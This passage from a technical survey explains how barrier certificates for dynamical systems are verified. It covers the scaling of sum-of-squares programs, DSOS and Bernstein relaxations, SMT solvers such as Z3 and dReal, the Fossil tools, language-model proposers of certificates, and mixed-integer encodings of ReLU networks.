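| 20 | 6 | 1,771 | 1,569,106 | 230,230 |
| 50 | 4 | 1,326 | 879,801 | 316,251 |

At a fixed degree, the growth is polynomial in n. For large n, doubling the number of variables multiplies the rows by about 2^d and the constraints by about 2^(2d), which is 4 and 16 at degree 4. Raising the degree also adds constraints quickly. With 10 variables, there are 1,001 constraints at degree 4, 8,008 at degree 6 and 43,758 at degree 8. A high degree may be needed, because the existence theorems for SOS proofs only guarantee one at some sufficiently high degree.

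The relevant degree is usually higher than that of B, because the Lie derivative ∇B·f has degree up to deg B + deg f − 1. A quartic B with cubic dynamics therefore needs the degree 6 rows of the table. Each SOS multiplier also adds its own Gram matrix.

Most SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which at each step solve a linear system with one unknown per equality constraint. Its matrix is usually dense, so memory grows with the square of the number of constraints and time with the cube. For 20 variables and degree 6, the matrix would have about 53 billion entries, or 424 gigabytes in double precision.

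Ahmadi, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Efficiency and Scalability of Sum of Squares Optimization*, timed how long the interior-point solver SeDuMi took to find the largest γ for which p − γ is SOS, where p is a random polynomial of degree 4. It took 0.1 seconds with 2 variables, 4.2 seconds with 10, 54 seconds with 14, 621 seconds with 18 and 1,807 seconds with 20. Between 18 and 20 variables, the number of constraints rose by a factor of 1.45 and the time by a factor of 2.9, close to the factor of 3.1 that would result if time grew with the cube of the number of constraints. These problems had a single SOS condition and no multipliers, so a barrier program with the same number of variables would be harder.

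Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, put the practical limit for unstructured problems of degree 4 or 6 at "a handful or a dozen variables" and considered 50 variables far out of reach. The ten-state life-support model was within this range partly because its Lie derivatives had degree at most 3.

### Valid inequalities with no SOS proof

A larger computer does not help if the polynomial is nonnegative but not SOS. Hilbert proved in 1888 that such polynomials exist. The first explicit example, from the 1960s, was Motzkin's polynomial:

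M = x1^4 x2^2 + x1^2 x2^4 − 3x1^2 x2^2 + 1.

To see why M is not SOS, suppose it were a sum of squares fi^2. Each fi would have degree at most 3. Setting x2 = 0 gives M = 1, and the leading terms of the squares cannot cancel, so no fi can contain a pure power of x1. Setting x1 = 0 rules out pure powers of x2 in the same way. The only monomials left for fi are 1, x1 x2, x1^2 x2 and x1 x2^2. The only way to get x1^2 x2^2 as a product of two of these is to square x1 x2, so the coefficient of x1^2 x2^2 in the sum is a sum of squares and cannot be −3. Adding a constant to M does not affect this argument, so even M + 1000 is not SOS.

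This can defeat the verification of a valid barrier function. Take the system

x1' = 0, x2' = 0, x3' = M(x1, x2),

with every state where x3 < 0 unsafe and B = x3. The Lie derivative of B is M, which is never negative, so x3 never decreases and B is valid. The SOS program over the whole state space needs a polynomial λ for which M + λx3 is SOS. Setting x3 = 0 would then make M itself SOS, so no λ of any degree works.

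Multiplying by a positive polynomial can make a proof possible. With s = x1^2 + x2^2,

s^2 M = x1^2 x2^2 (s + 1)(s − 2)^2 + (x1^2 − x2^2)^2.

The right side is SOS, and s^2 is positive everywhere except at the origin, where M = 1, so M is nonnegative everywhere. Emil Artin proved that every nonnegative polynomial has a proof of this general kind, because it can be written as a sum of squares of rational functions. Such proofs require a higher degree. Here the degree rises from 6 to 10, and the Gram matrix grows from 10 rows to 21. On a bounded region, Putinar's theorem guarantees a proof for M plus any positive constant, but again the required degree is not known in advance.

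The gap matters more for checking a given B than for finding one. Hall (2019), in *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials*, makes this point about Lyapunov functions, which prove stability by decreasing along trajectories. Many polynomials may satisfy the conditions, and the search succeeds if any one of them has an SOS proof, whereas a verifier checking a given B can vary only the multipliers.

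### Why a neural barrier function does not fit

Restricting B to polynomials is a limitation even when the dynamics are polynomial. Hall gives the example x1' = −x1 + x1 x2, x2' = −x2. Every trajectory converges to the origin, which can be proved with the Lyapunov function ln(1 + x1^2) + x2^2 but not with any polynomial one. Neural networks avoid this restriction, but SOS programming cannot check them directly.

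Sum-of-squares verification works by matching the coefficients of polynomials, but the usual activation functions are not polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial because it is zero for every negative input, and a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many roots. The function tanh is not one because it varies but stays between −1 and 1, and every nonconstant polynomial is unbounded.

Polynomial constraints can still describe a ReLU exactly, since z = max(0, y) holds if and only if z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0. Each neuron adds a variable z, so a network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons gives 138 variables. A general program of degree 4 in 138 variables has a Gram matrix of 9,730 rows and more than 16 million equality constraints. The derivative condition needs further variables to record which neurons are on.

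For tanh, lifting gives polynomial dynamics, because z = tanh(y) has the derivative z' = (1 − z^2)y'. But no polynomial equation relates z to y. The lifted program restricts z to values between −1 and 1 and has little other information about its value at a given state, so it can rarely prove that B is negative on the unsafe set.

The remaining option is to replace each activation function with a polynomial and bound the error. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU is

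y^2/2 + y/2 + 1/16,

with an error of at most 1/16. Higher degrees reduce this error, but they do not help with the Lie derivative, which depends on the slope of the activation function. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at y = 0, and the slope of a polynomial is continuous, so near zero it must be wrong by at least ½ on one side. Only treating y < 0 and y > 0 separately removes this error. Tanh is smooth, so polynomials can approximate both its value and its slope as closely as desired.

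The proof must then hold for every possible error within the bound. Chaubey and colleagues did this for two approximated functions, sine and cosine, by checking the four combinations of extreme errors in each sector. This gave 16 derivative conditions with 4 sectors and 64 with 16. The same scheme for 64 neurons would need 2^64 combinations. Treating each error as an extra variable avoids this but enlarges the Gram matrix. Polynomial degrees also multiply across layers, so cubic approximations in two hidden layers produce a B of degree 9. With 10 inputs and linear dynamics, the derivative condition would need 184,756 constraints and a Gram matrix with 3,003 rows, even without error variables.

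### Linear programs in place of semidefinite ones

One way to reduce the computation is to replace the requirement that the Gram matrix Q is positive semidefinite with a stronger condition that is easier to impose. Ahmadi and Majumdar use diagonal dominance. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, and the condition can be written as linear inequalities, so one can search for Q with a linear program. Polynomials with a Gram matrix of this kind are called DSOS, for diagonally dominant sum of squares.

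In terms of squares, a DSOS proof may use only single monomials and sums or differences of two monomials, each with a nonnegative weight. This is sometimes enough. The quartic that Papachristodoulou and Prajna decomposed with an SDP has the DSOS proof

2x1^4 + 2x1^3 x2 − x1^2 x2^2 + 5x2^4 = (x1^2 + x1 x2)^2 + (x1^2 − x2^2)^2 + 4x2^4.

But (x1 + 2x2)^2 is not DSOS, because its Gram matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the diagonal entry 1 is less than the off-diagonal entry 2. The larger class SDSOS (scaled diagonally dominant sum of squares) includes it, because each monomial can be rescaled first. Searching over SDSOS polynomials is a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than a linear program but much easier than an SDP. The polynomial (x1 + x2 + x3)^2 is not even SDSOS. Its Gram matrix is all ones, so rescaling would require three positive scale factors, each at least as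 large as the sum of the other two, which is impossible.

Every DSOS polynomial is SDSOS and every SDSOS polynomial is SOS, so a proof found this way is as valid as any other. However, the method can miss some proofs that an SDP would find. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) describes the solutions as feasible but possibly suboptimal. The Gram matrix stays the same size, with 879,801 entries to determine for 50 variables and degree 4, though a linear programming solver can handle far larger problems than an SDP solver. Ahmadi and Majumdar report solving problems well beyond the usual scale of SOS, including some from control, with what they consider reasonable losses of accuracy.

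Repeating the linear program with adjusted conditions can recover some of the lost proofs, but it takes more running time. However, Ahmadi and colleagues cite a result by Hamza Fawzi that no single second-order cone program can represent the SOS polynomials exactly, even for quartics in one variable.

Pond and Hale used DSOS to verify control barrier functions in 2023. Amorese and Lahijanian (2025), in *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions*, object that this approach is asymptotically incomplete because DSOS polynomials cannot approximate every nonnegative function. However, Ahmadi and Majumdar construct sequences of increasingly large classes, based on DSOS and SDSOS, that have convergence guarantees. Whether more computation eventually overcomes this limitation therefore depends on how the user enlarges the class.

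### Sparsity and faster solvers

Some large problems have structure that allows smaller matrices. For example, the earlier proof about Motzkin's polynomial first cut the candidate monomials from ten to four. SOS software can make similar reductions automatically from the exponents in p, without ruling out any SOS proof.

Correlative sparsity can be used when many pairs of variables never appear in the same monomial. The method builds a graph with one node per variable and joins two nodes if some monomial of p contains both variables. It then adds edges until every cycle of more than three nodes has a shortcut. Each maximal group of mutually connected variables gets its own small Gram matrix, in place of one matrix for all the variables.

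In a chain of 20 states where the motion of each state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, B can be restricted to a sum of terms that each involve two adjacent states. Every term of the Lie derivative then involves at most three consecutive states. At degree 4, the program needs 18 Gram matrices of 10 rows each instead of one with 231 rows. The saving depends on restricting B, since a general quartic would couple all 20 states. Even for a sparse polynomial, splitting the matrix can rule out a proof, because the squares in an ordinary SOS decomposition may mix variables from different groups.

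Every SOS program has another kind of sparsity. Each entry of Q contributes to exactly one coefficient of p, so with 10 variables and degree 4 only one in 1,001 entries of the constraint matrix is nonzero. Ahmadi and colleagues tested two solvers, SOSADMM and CDCS, that exploit sparsity and use a first-order method, which takes many fast steps instead of a few slow ones. On the 20-variable problem that took SeDuMi 1,807 seconds, SOSADMM took 2.4 seconds and CDCS took 4.7.

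The drawback is lower accuracy. The two solvers stopped at a tolerance of 10^−4, and SOSADMM's optimal value was within 0.05% of SeDuMi's. That is good enough for many optimisation problems, but a safety proof needs an exact identity and a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. An approximate solution is useful for verification only if the inequality has enough slack to absorb the error.

### Bernstein polynomials compared with SOS

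Amorese and Lahijanian tested another way to obtain a linear program. On the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomials of degree m are C(m, k) x^k (1 − x)^(m−k) for k = 0, ..., m. They are nonnegative on this interval and add up to 1, so a polynomial written as a weighted sum of them is never smaller than its smallest weight. The weights depend linearly on the polynomial's ordinary coefficients, so requiring every weight to be nonnegative gives a set of linear inequalities. The same idea works on boxes in any dimension.

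The bound can be loose. For x^2 − x + 0.3, whose minimum is 0.05, the weights at degree 2 are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, so the test fails. After splitting the interval at ½, the weights are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 on the left half and the same in reverse order on the right, so the test succeeds. Raising m also tightens the bound. An SOS program needs no splitting here, because the polynomial equals (x − ½)^2 + 0.05.

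In theory the Bernstein bounds converge faster. Their error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the known guarantee for SOS improves only logarithmically with the degree of the multipliers. Amorese and Lahijanian compared the two methods on systems with two and three variables, in which the state halves at each time step and receives a small random disturbance. Each method searched for a barrier function that gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, so higher is better. The "hard" versions had additional unsafe regions. The table gives each method's best bound with 8 gigabytes of memory.

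| Problem | Bernstein bound | Time (seconds) | SOS bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, simple | 0.997 | 68.4 | 0.998 | 1.9 |
| 2 variables, hard | 0.176 | 101 | 0.412 | 14.5 |
| 3 variables, simple | 0.732 | 17.9 | 0.997 | 37.4 |
| 3 variables, hard | 0 | 12.9 | 0.298 | 90.8 |

The number of constraints explains the result. On the hard problem with two variables, the best Bernstein program had only 93 unknowns but about 161,000 constraints, and finer subdivision required more memory than was available. The corresponding SOS program had about 115,000 unknowns and 3,000 constraints. SOS had numerical problems once the multipliers reached degree 28, but the Bernstein programs had none.

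These experiments concern synthesis, where the coefficients of B are unknown. Amorese and Lahijanian distinguish this from bounding a known polynomial, and they do not give the same warning about that case. If B is fixed, a program can compute the Bernstein weights directly and split only the boxes where some weight is negative, without solving a linear program. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well Bernstein polynomials work for verification.

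### A language model that proposes the barrier function

Fixing B turns the bilinear search for B and λ into a convex one. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) uses a language model to propose B. Given a text description of the dynamics and the sets, the model generates a polynomial, and an SDP solver then searches for the multipliers. As with any learner, a wrong proposal only wastes time.

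Ren and Zhao fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on 100,000 artificial examples. To make an example, they started from the answer. They drew a random polynomial B and constructed dynamics for which it is valid. With the sign of B reversed to match the convention here, the dynamics are

f = ∇B + S∇B,

where S is a random skew-symmetric matrix, so that v^T S v = 0 for every vector v. The Lie derivative is then |∇B|^2, which is never negative. They placed the initial and unsafe sets where B has suitable signs, and produced further examples by shifting and rescaling the coordinates.

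The test set was 1,000 new systems from the same generator. The method was compared with PENBMI, a solver that works on the bilinear problem directly. Both used degree-2 multipliers.

| Variables | Language model: success | Time (seconds) | PENBMI: success | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 0.5 | 54.8% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 61.6% | 1.1 | 38.8% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 50.8% | 1.7 | 24.8% | 38.3 |
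| 5 | 50.0% | 4.0 | 27.2% | 55.2 |

Overall, the language model succeeded on 61.0% of the systems and took 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 36.4% and 24.5 seconds for PENBMI. FOSSIL 2.0, which trains neural certificates and checks them with an SMT solver, succeeded on 58.7%. It did better than the language model on systems with two and three variables and worse on those with four and five. The language model was about 13 times faster than PENBMI overall and 22 times faster at most, which is less than the speedup of "several orders of magnitude" over traditional numerical methods claimed in the abstract.

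The test also favours the language model because the training examples have the same special form as the test systems. Ren and Zhao describe only one system from outside the generator, a three-variable model from the control literature, for which the language model produced a valid quadratic B. They also did not test the convex program with λ = 0, which is a more natural competitor than PENBMI. In every generated system the Lie derivative of the hidden B is |∇B|^2, which is a sum of squares, so the convex program could handle the derivative condition without a bilinear search, given a B of the right degree.

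Every test system was safe by construction, so in the 39% of cases that failed, a barrier function existed but the method did not prove one. The proposal step removes the bilinear search, but the final check is still an SDP that grows just as fast with n and d. The experiments used at most five variables, so they do not test whether good proposals help when that check is too large.

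## How do satisfiability solvers check a barrier function, and why do they slow down?

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. It takes a more general input than an SOS program. Here, the formula is built from equations and inequalities over the real numbers. To check a barrier function, the user gives the solver a formula that describes a violating state.

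### The formula for a violating state

For a barrier certificate B on a region X, a violating state is a solution of

(x in X0 and B(x) < 0) or (x in Xu and B(x) ≥ 0) or (x in X and B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0).

Peruffo and colleagues use this formula with the sign of B reversed. The barrier conditions begin with "for every state x", so their negation begins with "there is a state x". Solvers look for such an x by default, so the formula needs no quantifier. "Unsat" means no state satisfies any of the three parts, so B meets its conditions at every state, including those nobody sampled. If the answer is "sat", the solver also returns a state that violates a condition.

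An "unsat" result proves only the conditions that the user negated. The third part above negates the 2004 derivative condition, so the formula has no solution for x' = 1 and B = −x^3, even though that system is unsafe. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* by requiring a strictly positive Lie derivative on the boundary, which changes "< 0" to "≤ 0" in the third part. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) also use the strict condition in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*. With either condition, the proof covers a trajectory only while it stays in X.

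With a control input, the condition includes "there is an allowed input u", so its negation includes the universal quantifier "for every allowed input u". The usual solution is to fix a controller first and check the closed-loop system. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, point out that this can reject a valid control barrier function because the chosen controller is poor. For example, the earlier controller u = −x proves that B = 1 − x^2 is valid for x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, but with u = 0 the Lie derivative at x = 1 is −2 and the check fails. If each of k inputs has its own limits, one can also remove the quantifier exactly by requiring the inequality to fail at all 2^k corners of the input set.

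### Writing out the network neuron by neuron

Solvers do not have a built-in notion of a neural network, so the encoding gives each neuron its own variables. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their calculations with a network of two hidden neurons:

y1 = 0.1x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.5, y2 = 0.2x1 + 0.4x2 + 0.6,

z1 = σ(y1), z2 = σ(y2),

B = 0.7z1 + 0.8z2 + 0.9,

where σ is the activation function. The Lie derivative also needs the slopes d1 = σ'(y1) and d2 = σ'(y2). By the chain rule,

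∂B/∂x1 = 0.07d1 + 0.16d2, ∂B/∂x2 = 0.21d1 + 0.32d2.

Each neuron therefore adds two generally nonlinear relations, one for its value and one for its slope. For tanh, the slope relation is d = 1 − z^2. For ReLU, both relations split into cases, with z = 0 and d = 0 when y < 0, and z = y and d = 1 when y > 0. Peruffo and colleagues avoid the corner at y = 0 by using only smooth activation functions.

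Zhao and colleagues designed a smooth substitute called Bent ReLU:

σ(y) = y/2 + √(y^2/4 + ε), with ε = 0.0001.

It is useful because polynomial equations describe it exactly. Its value z is the only positive solution of z(z − y) = ε, and its slope d satisfies (d − ½)(z − y/2) = y/4. If the dynamics and the sets are also polynomial, the whole formula is polynomial.

### Exact answers for polynomials: Z3

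Z3 is a general-purpose SMT solver that reasons exactly about polynomial formulas. It relies on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins published in 1975. This method divides the space into finitely many cells. Within each cell, every polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign, so testing one point per cell decides the formula.

In the worked example, with x1' = −x1 + x2, x2' = −x2 and B = 1 − x1^2 − x2^2, the query for the boundary is

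1 − x1^2 − x2^2 = 0 and 2x1^2 − 2x1 x2 + 2x2^2 < 0.

The first step eliminates x2 by finding the values of x1 where the arrangement of the two curves changes. The circle extends from x1 = −1 to x1 = 1, which gives those two values. The second polynomial is zero only at the origin, which gives x1 = 0. The two curves could meet only where x1^4 − x1^2 + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. The three values divide the x1-axis into seven pieces, the values themselves and four intervals. Taking one x1 from each piece and solving B = 0 for x2 gives eight test points on the circle, one each at x1 = ±1 and two each at x1 = −½, 0 and ½. The Lie derivative at these points is between 1.13 and 2.87, so the query is unsatisfiable.

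Elimination becomes slow because it raises the degree. Here two quadratics produced a quartic, and in general eliminating one variable can square the degree. If the starting polynomials are quadratics in n variables, the last polynomial can have degree 2^(2^(n−1)), which is 16 for three variables, 65,536 for five and about 3 × 10^38 for eight. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Z3 often avoids much of this work because it tries values for one variable at a time and computes only the cells around values that fail, but it has the same worst case.

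### Pruning and splitting boxes: dReal

Unlike Z3, dReal can handle sines, exponentials and tanh, because it needs only guaranteed bounds on each function over an interval. It starts with a box that contains every state of interest, then alternates between pruning and splitting. Pruning uses interval arithmetic to remove parts of a box that cannot satisfy the formula. Splitting divides a box when the bounds don't determine whether any state in it satisfies the formula.

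Suppose dReal receives the same query on the square |x1| ≤ 2, |x2| ≤ 2. On the circle, x1^2 = 1 − x2^2 ≤ 1, and likewise for x2, so pruning reduces the square to |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 2 for both 2x1^2 and 2x2^2, and −2 to 2 for −2x1 x2. The Lie derivative is therefore between −2 and 6, which does not rule out a violation. dReal then splits the square into four quadrants and discards the two where x1 and x2 have opposite signs, because every term is nonnegative there. Two more rounds of splitting eliminate the other two quadrants. If each split makes four parts, sixteen boxes are enough for the whole proof.

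The same procedure works for tanh, whose values on the interval from a to b range from tanh a to tanh b. Zhao and colleagues used the solver iSAT3, which works on the same principle.

### When a reported violation may be false

A solver of this kind cannot keep splitting forever, so dReal stops at a tolerance δ that the user chooses, which Peruffo and colleagues set to 10^−6. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) provides the theoretical basis for dReal's answers. "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution. "Delta-sat" means that a solution exists after every equation and inequality has been loosened by δ. For the boundary condition, the loosened query is |B| ≤ δ and ∇B·f < δ. A solution to this query may be a true violation, or it may satisfy only the loosened version.

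The worked example causes no difficulty. On the unit circle its Lie derivative equals 2 − 2x1 x2, which is at least 1, so no state near the circle satisfies the loosened query when δ is small. Now keep B = 1 − x1^2 − x2^2 but change the system to

x1' = x2, x2' = −x1 − x2.

The Lie derivative, 2x2^2, is never negative, and the gradient of B is nonzero on the circle, so B is valid by Nagumo's theorem. At the state (1, 0), however, both B and the Lie derivative are zero. This state satisfies the loosened query for every positive δ, so dReal can report a false violation however small the tolerance is. Z3 returns "unsat", since 2x2^2 < 0 has no solution. If the user requires a strictly positive Lie derivative, (1, 0) violates the condition and even Z3 must reject this B.

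The candidate B = 1 − x1^2 − x1 x2 − x2^2 avoids this problem because its Lie derivative, x1^2 + x1 x2 + x2^2, equals 1 everywhere on the new boundary. It also proves safety for the sets used earlier, since its safe region contains the disc of radius ½ and stays within |x1| < 2. A false violation therefore does little harm in a search, where the learner receives one more training sample and may produce a candidate with a larger margin. When the task is to check one fixed B, a delta-sat result is inconclusive unless substituting the returned state confirms the violation.

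Lyapunov functions always have this difficulty at the equilibrium, where their derivative is zero. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) therefore excludes a small ball around the equilibrium when it checks a Lyapunov function with dReal.

### First attempts: train, then check

Zhao and colleagues describe their 2020 paper as the first to represent barrier certificates with neural networks. They trained each network until its loss on a grid of sample states was zero, then checked it once. Each network had one hidden layer of 10 or 20 Bent ReLU neurons. The grid had 65,536 points in the region X for the systems with two variables and about 2.1 million for the one with three.

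A grid can miss a violation if B changes quickly. Training enforces the derivative condition only at samples where |B| is small, and when B is steep, that region can be narrow enough to pass between grid points. Zhao and colleagues therefore limited the gradient of B by shrinking the weights during training.

For the final check, elimination on the full polynomial formula required too much computation. They replaced Bent ReLU with guaranteed linear bounds on 2, 4 or 6 pieces, and its slope with bounds on 6 pieces. They proved these bounds by exact elimination, which is feasible for a single neuron, and gave the resulting formula to iSAT3. The approximation and interval arithmetic add error, so the check can fail for a valid barrier certificate. To fix this, they continued training with larger safety margins until iSAT3 could complete the proof.

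### The counterexample-guided loop

Peruffo and colleagues used the solver during training, as the verifier in a loop with a learner. The loop ends when the solver returns "unsat" or time runs out. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* also combined training with verification, and trained the controller together with B.

The loop saves solver time in several ways. The derivative condition is the slowest to check because it involves the most complicated expression, on the thin set where B = 0, so the verifier checks it only after the initial and unsafe conditions have passed. If the check times out, the solver tries |B| < 0.05 instead of B = 0. This wider region can produce false violations, but if it contains no violation, neither does the boundary. When the solver finds a violating state, the program generates a cloud of points around it and moves them in the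 direction that makes the violation worse, so one slow solver call provides many training samples.

The table compares the run times the two groups published. Peruffo and colleagues used dReal for the first four systems and Z3 for the rest. Times are in seconds, and those for the loop are totals over all rounds.

| System | Variables | Zhao: training | Zhao: checking | Peruffo: training | Peruffo: checking | Rounds |
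|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 341 | 20.8 | 27.2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Exponential | 2 | 637 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 3,165 | 1,003 | 19.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1,731 | 635 | 64.3 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 2 | – | – | 9.0 | 15.5 | 8 |
| Linear, 4th order | 4 | – | – | 76.8 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Linear, 6th order | 6 | – | – | 74.9 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Linear, 8th order | 8 | – | – | 95.8 | 74.6 | 2 |

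Peruffo and colleagues emphasise that checking became up to five orders of magnitude faster. The loop explains why they needed only 500 or 1,000 initial samples, but not why the checks were faster, since two of the four shared systems needed only one round. Their choice of network is a more likely reason. Except for the "Polynomial" system, where they used tanh, their activation functions were powers of degree at most 3, and they put linear layers between the polynomial ones to keep the degree low. Such a network can be expanded into an ordinary polynomial. For obstacle avoidance, this is a quadratic in three variables, which has 10 coefficients however many neurons the network has, whereas the formula of Zhao and colleagues contained 10 separate Bent ReLU neurons.

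The three linear systems are an even clearer case. The networks had two neurons with activation functions of degree 1, so B was a linear function plus a constant. The dynamics were linear and the sets were balls. Each part of the violation formula therefore describes a convex set, and a convex optimisation solver could quickly decide whether that set is empty. Z3 still took 74.6 seconds with eight variables. Over 100 repeated runs, a call averaged 0.67 seconds with six variables and 32 seconds with eight.

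### Fossil

The Fossil tools turned this method into software that other researchers could use. The first version appeared in 2021. Fossil 2.0 added the solver cvc5 to Z3 and dReal, and it can train a controller at the same time as the certificate. It then checks the certificate for that controller.

Edwards and colleagues ran both versions ten times on each of two barrier problems with two variables. With five sigmoid neurons, version 1.0 succeeded once, after 100 seconds. Version 2.0 succeeded every time and took 7 seconds on average. With two layers of ten sigmoid neurons, version 1.0 succeeded five times and version 2.0 ten times, and the average time of a successful run fell from 102 seconds to 29. They attribute the improvement to a better loss function, better communication between learner and verifier, and more efficient software.

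The larger safety problems were still difficult. On a system with eight variables, Fossil 2.0 succeeded in 70% of runs and took 124 seconds on average, about three quarters of it in the solver. Here too the activation function had degree 1, so B was linear plus a constant. On a system with three variables, one input and 15 tanh neurons, it succeeded in 90% of runs and took 12 seconds, about four fifths of it in the solver. A run failed if it reached 25 rounds without a proof.

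### Why larger networks take longer

The effect of extra neurons depends on how the solver works. For exact polynomial reasoning, the number of variables matters most. If each hidden neuron adds two variables, a value and a slope, then a Bent ReLU network with 2 inputs and 10 hidden neurons has 22 variables, and elimination becomes impractical well below that number.

Piecewise linear neurons add case splits instead. A network with 20 ReLU neurons has 2^20 on-off patterns, or about a million, but most are impossible when there are few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, the neurons correspond to 20 lines that divide the plane into at most 211 regions, each with one pattern. A general solver still has to discover which patterns are impossible, and specialised solvers such as Reluplex postpone many of the splits. With six pieces for each slope, as in Zhao and colleagues' work, 10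 neurons have up to 60 million combinations and 20 have up to 4 × 10^15. Their two-variable systems with 10 neurons took 11 and 21 seconds to check, and the one with 20 neurons took 635 seconds. The systems also differed in other ways, so the increase is not due to the neurons alone.

In solvers based on intervals, the bounds become looser as expressions grow. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. Edwards and colleagues give a small network as an example:

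g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2.

For x ≥ 0, the smallest value of g is about 0.18, at x = 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, the first term is between 0 and 0.96 and the second is between −2.28 and 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.78 on g. This bound is too low because it combines the first term's value at x = 1 with the second term's value at x = 0. Splitting the interval at ¼ and ½ gives three smaller intervals with lower bounds of 0.12, 0.36 and 0.11, which proves that g is positive from 0 to 1. For x ≥ 1, the lower bound is 0.5 without any splitting.

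In deeper networks, each layer passes these loose bounds to the next. If the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 3, an interval can become three times as wide at every layer, or 27 times after three layers, even when the true output hardly changes. To tighten the bounds, the solver must use smaller boxes, and reducing their side length by a factor of 10 requires up to 1,000 times as many boxes in three dimensions and 10^8 times as many in eight. For the boundary condition, pruning keeps only the boxes near B = 0, which lowers the exponent by about one.

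### What followed

In 2020, proving any neural barrier certificate over a whole region was new, and systems with eight variables were at the limit of the solvers. Researchers have since reused the certificates and tried to avoid using the solvers. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses Fossil to produce certified examples as training data. In *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues kept the counterexample loop but gave the networks a special structure to avoid depending on an SMT solver. Zhang and colleagues developed a method for ReLU networks that does not fix a controller.

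SMT solvers remain useful for the easier conditions. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, and checks them with the SMT solvers Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal and the proof assistant Lean. It verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems. SMT solvers alone left 22 of those 81 certificates unresolved.

One of their examples uses the same B = 1 − x1^2 − x2^2 for a controlled system with a cosine in its dynamics. SMT solvers proved three of its four conditions. For the derivative condition, Z3 and Yices did not support the cosine, dReal needed bounds on the variables, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. Cao and colleagues then proved in Lean that the Lie derivative is at least 0.3 on the boundary. dReal could still have been tried, because B = 0 implies that both variables lie between −1 and 1, so adding those bounds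 to the query would not exclude any violation. The margin of 0.3 is also far larger than the 10^−6 tolerance that Peruffo and colleagues used.

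## How can a ReLU barrier function be checked exactly, with mixed integer programming or region by region?

A ReLU network is affine on each activation region, which is a set of states where the same neurons are on. Its barrier conditions therefore split into finitely many cases. Mixed integer programming (MIP) uses an optimiser to search the on-off combinations. Another approach lists the activation regions and checks them one at a time.

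### One neuron as four inequalities

Let y be the input to a neuron, known to lie between −1 and 3, and let z = max(0, y) be its output. Linear inequalities in y and z alone cannot describe this relation, because their solutions form a convex set and the graph of ReLU has a bend. One extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, solves the problem:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ y + (1 − a), z ≤ 3a.

If a = 0, the first and last inequalities give z = 0, and the second then gives y ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and third give z = y, and the first then gives y ≥ 0. In each case the remaining inequality holds because y is between −1 and 3. For general bounds l ≤ y ≤ u, the last two inequalities become z ≤ y − l(1 − a) and z ≤ ua. A neuron whose bounds have the same sign needs no variable a, since it is always on or always off.

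To check that B ≥ 0 on the initial set, the user writes these inequalities for every neuron and minimises B over the set. A nonnegative minimum proves the condition. If the minimum is negative, the state that attains it violates the condition. With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2^k on/off combinations, so a network with hidden layers of 20 and 16 neurons has up to 2^36, or about 69 billion.

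The solver avoids checking most combinations of 0 and 1 by first letting each neuron's a take any value from 0 to 1. This gives a linear program whose minimum is at most the true minimum, so if the program's minimum is nonnegative, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, sets its a to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and repeats. It drops a subproblem as soon as its lower bound is nonnegative. In the worst case this still takes exponential time.

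The bounds l and u affect how early the solver can drop a subproblem. For the neuron above, a fractional a allows any z up to ¾(y + 1), so at y = 0 the output could be 0.75 instead of 0. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing ReLU Neural Networks with Two Hidden Layers as Barrier Certificates*, suggest computing the bounds with interval arithmetic or setting them to −10^9 and 10^9. The fixed bounds are valid, but they allow an output of 500 million at y = 0, so they barely constrain a neuron's output until the solver fixes a.

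### The derivative condition

The variable a is also the slope of the ReLU. For one hidden layer with B = d + the sum of cj zj and yj = wj·x + rj, the Lie derivative is therefore

∇B·f = the sum over j of aj cj (wj·f(x)).

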